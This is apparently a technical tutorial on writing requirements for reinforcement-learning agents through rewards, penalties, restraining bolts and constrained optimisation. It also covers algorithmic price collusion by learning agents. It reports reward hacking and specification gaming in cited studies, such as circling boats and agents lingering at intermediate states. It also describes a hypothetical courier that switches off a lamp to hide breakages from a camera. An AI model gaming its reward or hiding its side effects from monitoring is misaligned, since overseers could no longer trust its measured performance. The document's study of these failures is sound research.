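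The programs settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level, which is the price at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price. Nobody had designed or instructed the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. Prices also stayed substantially above the competitive level with three or four firms.

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices high, so Calvano and colleagues did not count high prices alone as collusion. They forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its price as well, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

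A rule against colluding could take three forms here:

| Kind of rule | What it would prohibit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Prices that stay above the competitive level | Somebody has to estimate that level, and no firm controls its rival's price |
| Behaviour | Answering a rival's price cut with another cut | Honest competitors match each other's cuts too |
| Intention | Keeping a price high so that the rival does the same | Somebody has to find out what the high price is for |

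*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" to describe an outcome, and cites the view that high prices harm consumers whatever policy produces them. Competition authorities, however, typically pursue explicit agreements, and these programs made none. The firm's instructions wouldn't help a prosecutor either, because the reward is based only on profit, which every firm may seek.

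A later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), casts doubt on the punishment explanation. It repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same high prices and the same response to a forced cut. It then froze the policies and tested other disturbances. When one program was forced to raise its price, the other cut its own in 960 pairs, as if the first had cut its price. In 914 pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. A return to high prices after a cut is therefore weak evidence of a punishment scheme, since these pairs would return after any change in prices.

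They also matched programs from different pairs. The average price was 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level in the original pairs, but fell to 13% in the new pairs. The programs had no collusive strategy they could use against a new rival.

Finally, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked whether a program could profit by cheating on its partner. A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but a program that planned the best possible response to its frozen partner could have raised its profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting before finding the better plan.

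The result of the intention test depends on which alternative we compare with the program's high price. On average, a one-round cut gains 0.035 immediately and then loses 0.208 as prices fall. The cut would presumably be profitable if the rival's price were certain to stay high, so the program seems to keep its own price high in order to keep the rival's high. The better plan would be profitable even without that certainty, so compared with it, the program's high price serves no purpose and is a mistake. Excluding the better plan because the program doesn't believe in it would require treating the program's values as beliefs. That is hard to do when many of its values for untried situations are left over from the start of training.

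These findings concern programs with small tables in one simulated market. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, the best response still gained 10.4%. In the original study, programs that had not trained together also regained some of their coordination when they kept learning for tens of thousands more rounds. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

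Firms can instead use language models, which accept instructions, but the results vary. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a prompt to avoid collusion brought prices below the competitive level and close to cost. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning reduced excess prices without eliminating them, and that changing the payoffs or adding a new competitor worked better. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a small reasoning model told to avoid collusion raised its average price from 1.67 to 1.90, close to the monopoly price of 1.93, and earned less than before.

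### Model-free networks that make plans

Ashton and Franklin's claim that a model-free agent cannot predict its effects holds for a plain table of values, but not for every neural network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes an exception, an agent that plays Sokoban. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which way the agent would next push a box off each square. These probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board, so the network had evidently done much of the forecasting itself.

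To change the agent's plans, they built puzzles in which a box had a short and a long route to its target, and the agent normally chose the short one. They added the signal for "no box will leave this square" along the short route and the signal for a push towards the long route. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent solved the puzzle by the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% with random signals. Similar changes to the agent's own walking route worked 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% with random signals.

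This is consistent with Yau and colleagues' proof, which concerns what one can infer from values, not from the rest of a network. It also suggests that one could tell a model-free agent what to do by editing its plan directly. However, the network's internal layout matched the squares of the board, and the network performed several rounds of computation before each move. The researchers also had to guess which concepts to look for. They found signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but it is still unknown whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan. A probe for deception would be much harder to train, because someone would first have to label examples with what the agent wanted its listener to believe.

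### When an agent must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that certain agents cannot avoid learning a model, however they were built. Their theorem concerns agents that take a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition, with an error of at most:

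$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose somebody replaces the vase whenever it breaks. We tell the robot to turn either left or right and then pass the vase 20 times, with at most $k$ breakages if it turned left or more than $k$ if it turned right. A competent robot chooses the option more likely to succeed. If the vase has a 0.2 probability of breaking on each pass, there is a 59% chance of more than 3 breakages, so the robot turns right when $k$ is 3. There is a 63% chance of at most 4, so it turns left when $k$ is 4. From this switch, we can infer that the vase breaks about 4 times in 20 passes, which gives a probability of about 0.2 per pass.

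The estimate is accurate only if the agent can handle long goals. For $P = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error is 0.19 when $n$ is 11, which is almost as large as the probability itself. It falls to 0.06 when $n$ is 101.

The theorem also requires that the environment be finite with fixed probabilities, that the agent observe it fully, and that the agent be able to get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes permanent damage, so the vase example needed someone to replace the vase. It also excludes Sokoban, where some pushes make the puzzle unsolvable. The theorem does not cover the ordinary courier, which has one reward and takes no goals. Richens and colleagues proved separately that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action need no model.

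Later work relaxes some of these conditions and casts doubt on others. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they see only partly, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. The extension is weaker than it sounds, because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent can achieve them optimally by wandering at random. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, showed that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify the agent's model one transition at a time. Their procedure compares each estimated probability with the true one, which the designer must therefore already know. In a small experiment, though,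 Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed some goals completely.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. The agent might not use one when it acts. A designer could use the reconstructed model to calculate which outcomes serve the agent's goal, but this would not show whether the agent chose its actions for those outcomes.

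### Choosing between the two

The designer of a model-free agent doesn't have to build a model. The designer can still influence the agent through its reward, available actions and training situations. A separate component with its own model, such as a shield, can also block some of the agent's actions. But if the designer later wants to know what the agent expected, somebody must have kept a belief map or the training environment.

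With a model-based agent, the designer can refer to predicted outcomes directly. The courier could reject any route on which its model estimates a chance of breaking the vase above 5%, and would then take the long route. This protection depends on the model's accuracy. If the model wrongly estimates the chance on the short route at 2% instead of 20%, the robot will take that route because the estimate is below the limit.

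Planning also makes some unwanted strategies easier to find. A model-based courier could calculate that switching off the lamp would hide breakages from the camera. A model-free courier would have to try the switch during training to learn this, and someone might notice.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes some recent systems that learn to predict the world and choose actions in a single model. The designer of such a system needs to check whether its actions depend on its predictions, because if they don't, a rule about predicted outcomes will not control what the agent does. For a requirement about intention, the designer needs inspectable predictions and a way to test which of them the agent acts on. With a table-based Q-learner, the designer has to arrange for both before training begins.

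## Writing the requirement into the reward

Because a Q-learning courier cannot follow the instruction "spare the vase", the designer can teach it to avoid the corridor by reducing the reward for trips through there. To write a requirement into the reward, the designer chooses what the reward can depend on and how large each penalty should be, then works out which policy would earn the most reward and checks whether anyone would want it.

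### Choosing what the reward depends on

A reward can depend on the final state of an episode, on single actions or on the episode's history. For "leave the vase whole", the designer can penalize the robot if the vase is in pieces when the trip ends. For "stay out of the corridor", the designer can penalize the step into the corridor. "Do not use the same door twice" needs a reward that depends on history. None of these rewards can directly express a rule about intention, and even a correct reward may leave the agent with the wrong aim.

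### Setting the penalty

Suppose each breakage costs the courier $c$. The short route is then worth $10 - 3 - 0.2c$, and the long route is still worth 4. The long route wins only if

$$7 - 0.2c < 4, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c > 15$$

A penalty for entering the corridor only has to exceed 3, because the robot receives it on every trip through the corridor, whereas it receives the penalty for breaking the vase on only one trip in five. Neither penalty requires the robot to represent the vase, since its estimate of the short route's value falls as it receives the penalties. However, somebody has to detect the breakages during training to apply the breakage penalty.

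The threshold of 15 depends on every other number in the problem. If the long route took 10 steps, it would be worth 0, and the penalty would have to exceed 35. If the designer instead discounted rewards at 0.9 and the vase broke on the second step, the threshold would be about 23. A penalty of 20 would be too small in both cases.

Raising the delivery reward on both routes makes no difference without discounting, since it adds the same amount to each. A bonus for the short route alone does matter. Suppose the office starts paying an extra $B$ for deliveries made within three steps. The robot now prefers the short route whenever

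$$B > 0.2c - 3$$

The robot goes back into the corridor for any bonus above 1 if the penalty is 20, and for any bonus above 17 if the penalty is 100. A large enough bonus will outweigh any fixed penalty, because the penalty only lowers the reward by a set amount when something breaks. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, note that good and bad come in degrees, while right and wrong do not. A designer who writes a ban into the reward as a penalty therefore represents a wrong action as one that is worse by some amount, such as 20.

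An enormous penalty causes a different problem, because it can make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose the long route is closed, so the robot can only take the short route or stay at its desk, which earns 0. If the penalty for a breakage is more than 35, the robot stays at its desk and delivers nothing. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car for which avoiding collisions takes absolute priority. Because every journey carries some risk, the car's best policy is to stay in the garage.

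### The reward hypothesis and its limits

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals the reward hypothesis holds for, that is, which goals a single reward signal can capture. They treat a goal as a preference between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and show that it must meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** the preference ranks any two options, even if only as equally good.
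- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor and changes nothing else.

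The first four conditions are enough to give every history a utility. The designer could then define the reward for each step as the utility that step adds, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition guarantees a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

Some reasonable goals don't meet these conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that completeness rules out values that cannot be compared, and some philosophers believe happiness and justice are such values. Independence rules out some forms of caution.

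A cautious designer might prefer an agent that reliably earns 5 to one that has an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble earns 5.5 on average. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can rank individual histories as the original does but value large returns less steeply, if it has to work for every conceivable history. Any Markov reward that keeps the same ranking can only shift or rescale the returns. The intuition is that whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that. A reward tailored to one known environment can sometimes produce the desired caution, but may fail in another.

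They also proved that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. This excludes most limits on harm. Suppose the office will accept a breakage on 5% of trips. The courier should then take the short route on a quarter of its trips, for an average return of 4.75. If it takes the short route with probability $p$ and pays $c$ per breakage, its expected return is

$$4 + p\,(3 - 0.2c)$$

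This is highest at $p = 1$ when $c$ is below 15 and at $p = 0$ when $c$ is above 15. At exactly 15, every value of $p$ does equally well. No penalty makes $p = 1/4$ the only best choice, which is one reason designers often keep a separate limit on cost.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton had earlier written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputed their preference for a single number. Skalse and Abate's proofs support the claim about weighted combinations, but not the claim about risk, at least for Markov rewards.

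Another difficult instruction is "always be able to return to the start", which is about what the agent could do rather than what it does. In any one building, a designer could list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise them. But Skalse and Abate showed that no single reward expresses such a requirement in every environment.

These limits matter less if the designer only wants one particular policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a simple reward for any deterministic policy, with +1 for the action it prescribes in each state and −1 for any other. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves the agent little to discover. Skalse and Abate ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

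### A task that no Markov reward can express

Suppose the courier passes through two halls on every trip and can keep to the left or the right in each. To spread the wear on the carpets, the office wants it to use opposite sides, so only left-right and right-left are acceptable. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that in a task of this kind no Markov reward can make both acceptable policies optimal without making the unacceptable ones optimal too.

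The proof takes a few lines. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for each side of the first hall, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ those for the second. Suppose both acceptable policies earn the highest possible return, $M$:

$$x_L + y_R = M \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_R + y_L = M$$

Adding the two equations and regrouping the terms gives

$$(x_L + y_L) + (x_R + y_R) = 2M$$

The brackets hold the returns of left-left and right-right. Neither can exceed $M$, so both must equal $M$, and the unacceptable policies are optimal too. Even the weaker requirement that both acceptable policies have higher returns than both unacceptable ones can't be met, since the two pairs always have the same total return.

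The same holds in larger problems. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state it visits. If two optimal policies take different actions in two states that the agent always visits, their actions in each state must have equal Q-values, so any combination of those actions is also optimal.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or reports that none exists. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them by a single action. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

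### Rewards that depend on history

The carpet problem disappears if the reward in the second hall can depend on what the robot did in the first. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) proposes a convenient way to write such rewards. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state when certain events happen and outputs a reward each time. For the two halls, it needs three states: "no hall yet", "went left" and "went right". It outputs a reward of 1 if the robot chooses the other side in the second hall.

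The designer adds the machine's state to what the agent observes. This makes the reward Markov again, so ordinary Q-learning works. In the second hall, the courier learns one value for going right when the machine's state is "went left" and another when it is "went right".

Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, but a machine with finitely many states cannot count without an upper limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that standard machines also output fixed numbers, so they cannot represent noisy rewards. The paper extends them to do so.

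De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, put the history-dependent part into a separate component, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The designer writes requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "A never happens" or "B holds until C". Software converts each formula into an automaton, and the agent receives its ordinary reward $R$ plus a reward $r_i$ for each formula that its history satisfies at that step:

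$$R' = R + \sum_{i\,:\,\text{formula } i \text{ holds}} r_i$$

The agent also observes the state of each automaton, but not the facts that determine it. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party and cannot tell the guests apart. The bolt has access to each guest's identity and age and to what they have received. Its formula requires one drink and one snack for everybody and no alcohol for minors. The robot learned to do this in a simulation with two guests. In the video game Breakout, two agents with different abilities learned under the same bolt to clear the columns of bricks from left to right.

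### Charging for violations instead of paying for compliance

Restraining bolts can backfire when a rule applies only in some situations. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) studied a simulated merchant that gathers wood and ore and carries them to a market past bandits. The rule "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" is satisfied wherever there is no tree, so the merchant earned the reward for compliance on almost every step. In the experiments, agents prolonged their episodes to collect more of this reward and got stuck in cycles.

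A worked example about a merchant shows that changing the size of the reward may not help. With a discount factor of 0.9, no reward per step meets both of the necessary conditions. It must exceed 103.1 for the merchant to do better by obeying the rule than by cutting the wood, but it must stay below 60.0 for him to do better by finishing the trip than by lingering among the bandits.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the scheme and penalised the merchant for violations, so it no longer earned a reward for obeying a rule that did not apply. They also reset the automaton after each violation, because otherwise a merchant that had already entered one dangerous area would have had no reason to avoid the next.

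Separate penalties can also cover what an agent should do after breaking a rule. The merchant received a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and a further 120 if it was attacked there and did not give up its goods. When the only way forward led through a dangerous area, it entered and gave up its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area that it could go around.

The researchers found these penalties by trial and error. A year later, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) showed how to calculate the smallest penalties that suffice, much as we calculated 15 for the courier. The designer ranks the rules by priority. The algorithm finds the policies that would be optimal under some set of penalties, then solves for the lowest penalties that put the desired policy ahead of the others. For the two rules about dangerous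 areas, it gave 2.9 and 67.7 instead of 5 and 120.

A correct penalty still enforces only the rule as written. When the only rule was a ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out, because every route to the market passed through one. It set off for the market once the researchers added a higher-priority rule to get there before sunset. Calculating the penalties for those two rules took about two and a half hours, even though the merchant's world is a small grid.

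For larger problems, designers have to search for penalties instead. Neufeld and colleagues did this for a rule against eating ghosts in Pac-Man. Without the rule, an agent using a neural-network version of Q-learning ate 3.7 ghosts per game and scored 1,490 on average. With the rule, it ate 0.009 per game and scored 869. Much of the drop comes from obeying the rule, since each ghost is worth 200 points. The agent won more of its games with the rule (93%) than without it (84%).

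A later experiment added a conflicting rule of higher priority, requiring the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. An agent trained with PPO broke the higher-priority rule in about 4% of games and ate roughly one ghost per game, close to the minimum that the conflict allows. A Q-learning agent with the same penalties broke that rule in 41% of games and won only 18%. The penalties had been chosen for PPO, and these results show that penalties that suit one learning algorithm can work poorly with another.

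### Speeding up learning without changing the goal

A courier that starts by moving at random may take a long time to make its first delivery, so designers often add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) recalls two cases in which this went wrong. An agent learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for moving closer to its goal, and learned to circle the goal without reaching it. An agent in a boat race earned rewards for hitting targets along the course, and drove in circles hitting the same targets without finishing a lap.

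Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe way to shape rewards in 1999. The designer gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it is, and adds the following reward to each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

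If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the discounted shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't affect because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

For the courier, the potential could be minus the number of steps to the destination by the quickest route, with $\gamma = 1$. The robot gains 1 for each step closer and loses 1 for each step away. The potential is −3 at the start and 0 at the destination, so both routes gain 3 in total. Their total rewards are now 10 and 7, with the same gap as before. Suppose the designer instead adds a reward of 3 for each step closer and no extra penalty for moving away. A step back and a step forward then bring a penalty of 2 and a reward of 3, a net gain of 1, so the robot can collect reward forever without delivering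 anything.

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, so it cannot protect the vase. Suppose the potential is −20 while the vase is broken. The robot loses 20 when it breaks the vase, but gets the 20 back when the trip ends and the potential returns to zero, so the short route still has the highest return. To prevent breakage, a penalty has to change the robot's total return.

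### Means treated as ends

Marklund and colleagues show that a badly shaped reward can easily ruin a policy. Their example has three states: a waiting state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1 and a goal worth a large reward. The agent can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, where it can also stay. After reaching the goal, it returns to the waiting state, where it usually spends a long time.

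Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state on each step. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns (1,000 − 1) / 102, or about 9.8 per step. If the designer gives a reward of 50 in the intermediate state because it leads to the goal, the cycle earns about 10.3 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 50 per step. The trained agent stays there forever and gets −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. Even a reward of 10, one hundredth of the goal's reward, would cause this.

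The harm comes from repeatedly rewarding the agent for a promising state. If the designer used the 50 as a potential instead, the agent would gain it on arriving, lose it on leaving and receive nothing extra for staying.

The same mistake can enter rewards learned from people's choices. Common methods show people two short clips of behaviour and assume they choose the one that contains more reward, but people also consider what each clip will lead to. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps in this way, the learned reward equals the long-term value of each state, up to a constant. The program is then rewarded for reaching a useful intermediate state as if that state were itself a goal.

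They point to an agent that played the game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. It had to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder that is rewarded each time a patient briefly resists a compulsion. It might encourage short abstentions indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming. Their theorem on slight errors covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever agents can rarely revisit the goal and can easily linger on the way to it.

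### Penalising side effects in general

No designer can list every object that a robot might break. A side-effect penalty instead charges the agent for disturbing the world at all:

$$R' = R - \lambda\,D(s', b)$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. One way to define $D$ is by how many states the agent could reach from $b$ but not from $s'$. Once the vase is broken, the agent can't reach any state in which it is whole. If $D$ is 1 for a broken vase and 0 otherwise, $\lambda$ must again exceed 15 to protect the vase.

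The designer doesn't have to mention the vase, but the penalty may also discourage changes people want, such as delivering a parcel that nobody can send back. Skalse and Abate note that it is natural to express work on side effects in terms of what remains possible. The agent therefore needs some estimate of which states it can still reach, which a plain Q-learner doesn't have.

### How a bad reward shows up

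A training curve usually plots the return, so it can look perfect when the reward is wrong. For the courier that switches off the corridor lamp, the curve climbs to 6 and stays there. Only an inspection of the vase would reveal the breakages. The designer needs a held-out measure like this inspection, which tracks the requirement but is never used to compute the reward.

Comparing the return with other measurements can also suggest what has gone wrong:

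| What the designer observes | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The return rises but deliveries do not | The robot can collect a reward for progress repeatedly |
| Episodes run until time is up | The reward pays for compliance on every step, or penalties make the task not worth doing |
| Deliveries are frequent and so are breakages | The penalty is below the threshold |
| Recorded breakages fall but inspections still find them | The robot is avoiding the record and not the breakage |

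Abel and colleagues used a measure of this kind in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. They plotted how closely the learned policy matched a set of acceptable policies, which were very cautious near the fire. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the policy converged to a close but incomplete match. With a reward from their algorithm, Q-learning quickly found an acceptable policy.

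Designers who try many penalties should also retest the best one with newly trained policies, because the best result in a search is partly luck. After 100 trials for each set of rules in Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new policies with the chosen penalties and ran each for 10,000 games. They reported those results rather than the best ones from the search.

The test should also cover new environments. A courier trained with a penalty of 20 takes the long route in its own building, but it would learn to use the corridor if it trained with the same penalty in a building where the long route has 10 steps. Some tasks may require adjusting the penalty for each building. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

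## Limiting expected cost with constrained policy methods

Constrained methods let the designer directly specify a rate for a behaviour, such as the courier taking the short route on exactly a quarter of its trips, which no fixed penalty would achieve. The designer counts violations in a separate signal, called the cost, and limits its expected total. The training algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest return within that limit.

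### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions $C_k$ to the usual states, actions and rewards, each with a limit $d_k$. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

In the courier example, each broken vase adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 0.05 expected breakages per trip. The best policy is the mixture described earlier, which takes the short route a quarter of the time and has an expected return of 4.75.

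A courier limited to a single route would have to take the long one, for a return of 4. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not.

The usual way to solve the problem is to combine the return and the costs in one expression, the Lagrangian:

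$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \left(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\right)$$

Each multiplier $\lambda_k$ is a price, at least 0, for exceeding a limit. The policy should make $L$ as large as possible, and the multipliers should make that maximum as small as possible. For the courier, with $p$ again the probability of taking the short route,

$$L(p, \lambda) = 4 + 3p - \lambda(0.2p - 0.05) = 4 + 0.05\lambda + p\,(3 - 0.2\lambda)$$

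If $\lambda$ is below 15, the best reply is always the short route, and $L$ is $7 - 0.15\lambda$. If it is above 15, the best reply is always the long route, and $L$ is $4 + 0.05\lambda$. $L$ is lowest at $\lambda = 15$, where it equals 4.75, so 15 is the right multiplier. It also measures how much reward the office gives up by keeping the limit strict. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would let the robot take the short route on 30% of trips and earn 0.15 more reward, which is 15 for each extra breakage allowed.

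At 15, however, every mixture of the two routes does equally well, as it would with a fixed penalty of 15, so the algorithm must also check the cost against the limit.

### Updating the policy and the multiplier in turn

Most constrained methods repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, recording rewards and costs separately.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm, using $R - \lambda C$ as the reward.
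3. Raise the multiplier if the average cost $\hat{J}_C$ was above the limit, and lower it if the cost was below:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\right)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 10, the step size $\eta$ is 20, and the courier robot takes the short route on 60% of trips. It breaks 0.12 vases per trip, which is 0.07 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by $20 \times 0.07 = 1.4$ to 11.4. As with a fixed penalty, the robot can be model-free.

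The difficulty is that the policy and the multiplier keep reacting to each other. Suppose the courier switches completely to whichever route is better at the current price:

| Round | Multiplier before | Route | Breakages per trip | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | Short | 0.2 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | Long | 0 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 16.5 | Long | 0 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 15.5 | Long | 0 | 14.5 |

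The cycle then repeats. Averaged over the four rounds, the courier breaks 0.05 vases per trip and earns 4.75, as it should, but none of the four policies is the right one. If the designer stops training after round 1, the office gets a robot that always takes the short route.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain that the standard updates guarantee convergence only on average, while people deploy the last model. Making the changes gradual doesn't solve this. In a simple example with the same structure as the courier's Lagrangian, they show that each step takes the policy and the multiplier slightly further from the solution as they circle it.

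The office could keep all four of the courier's policies and pick one at random before each trip. But *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that averaging the parameters of a large model is not an option. Its alternative is a fixed penalty on the amount by which the *average* cost exceeds the limit:

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\left(J_C(\pi) - d,\ 0\right)$$

For the courier, any $\lambda$ above 15 now makes $p = 0.25$ the only best choice. At $\lambda = 20$, the mixture scores 4.75, while either route alone scores 4. This is consistent with the earlier result about fixed penalties, because the robot is now penalised only when its breakages over many trips exceed the limit, rather than for each breakage.

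Other remedies change how the multiplier moves. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a controller from engineering:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,\xi + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the accumulated excess and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost. The ordinary update uses only the accumulated excess, so it responds late and overshoots. Li and colleagues instead base each update on a prediction of the next one. They proved that the last policy then converges to the solution if the policy can take any form, and to somewhere near the solution if the policy is a neural network.

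### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, aimed to keep the agent close to its limit throughout training. Each of their updates solves a small constrained problem of its own:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d, \quad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

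The advantage $A$ measures how much more return an action brings in a given state than the old policy's average choice, and $A_C$ does the same for cost. The first constraint uses data from the old policy $\pi_k$ to estimate the new policy's cost. That estimate is reliable only if the two policies are similar, so the second constraint keeps the distance $D$ between them below $\delta$. The set of policies within this distance of $\pi_k$ is the trust region.

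The standard loop carries its multiplier over from one round to the next, while this method computes a new one for every update. A courier that starts by taking the short route on 10% of trips would take it more often after each update until it reached 25%. If an update leaves the cost too far above the limit, the next one only reduces the cost, regardless of the reward.

Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact update can exceed the limit by at most

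$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy there instead of the old one. At $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so the theorem says little about how small the violations will be in practice. The working algorithm also solves the problem only approximately.

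The experiments are better evidence. In some tasks, simulated robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In others, they collected apples while avoiding bombs. The new method brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task, while the standard loop often overcorrected or undercorrected. In one case, a four-legged robot trained with the standard loop stayed near its limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Fixed penalties worked even worse for this robot. With a penalty of 1, its costs were very high, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

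*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering many kinds of robot, found that methods based on multipliers were generally the safest. Methods based on constrained policy optimisation kept more of the reward but became less safe on complex robots.

### Specifying behaviour for video-game characters

Roy and colleagues at the games company Ubisoft used constraints to describe how a character should behave. They first showed how hard this is with penalties alone. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, and it met this requirement with all seven penalty sizes they tried. When they added a second requirement, to stay out of lava 99% of the time, only two of the 49 combinations of penalties produced a character that met both requirements and still navigated well. When they added a third, not to run out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked.

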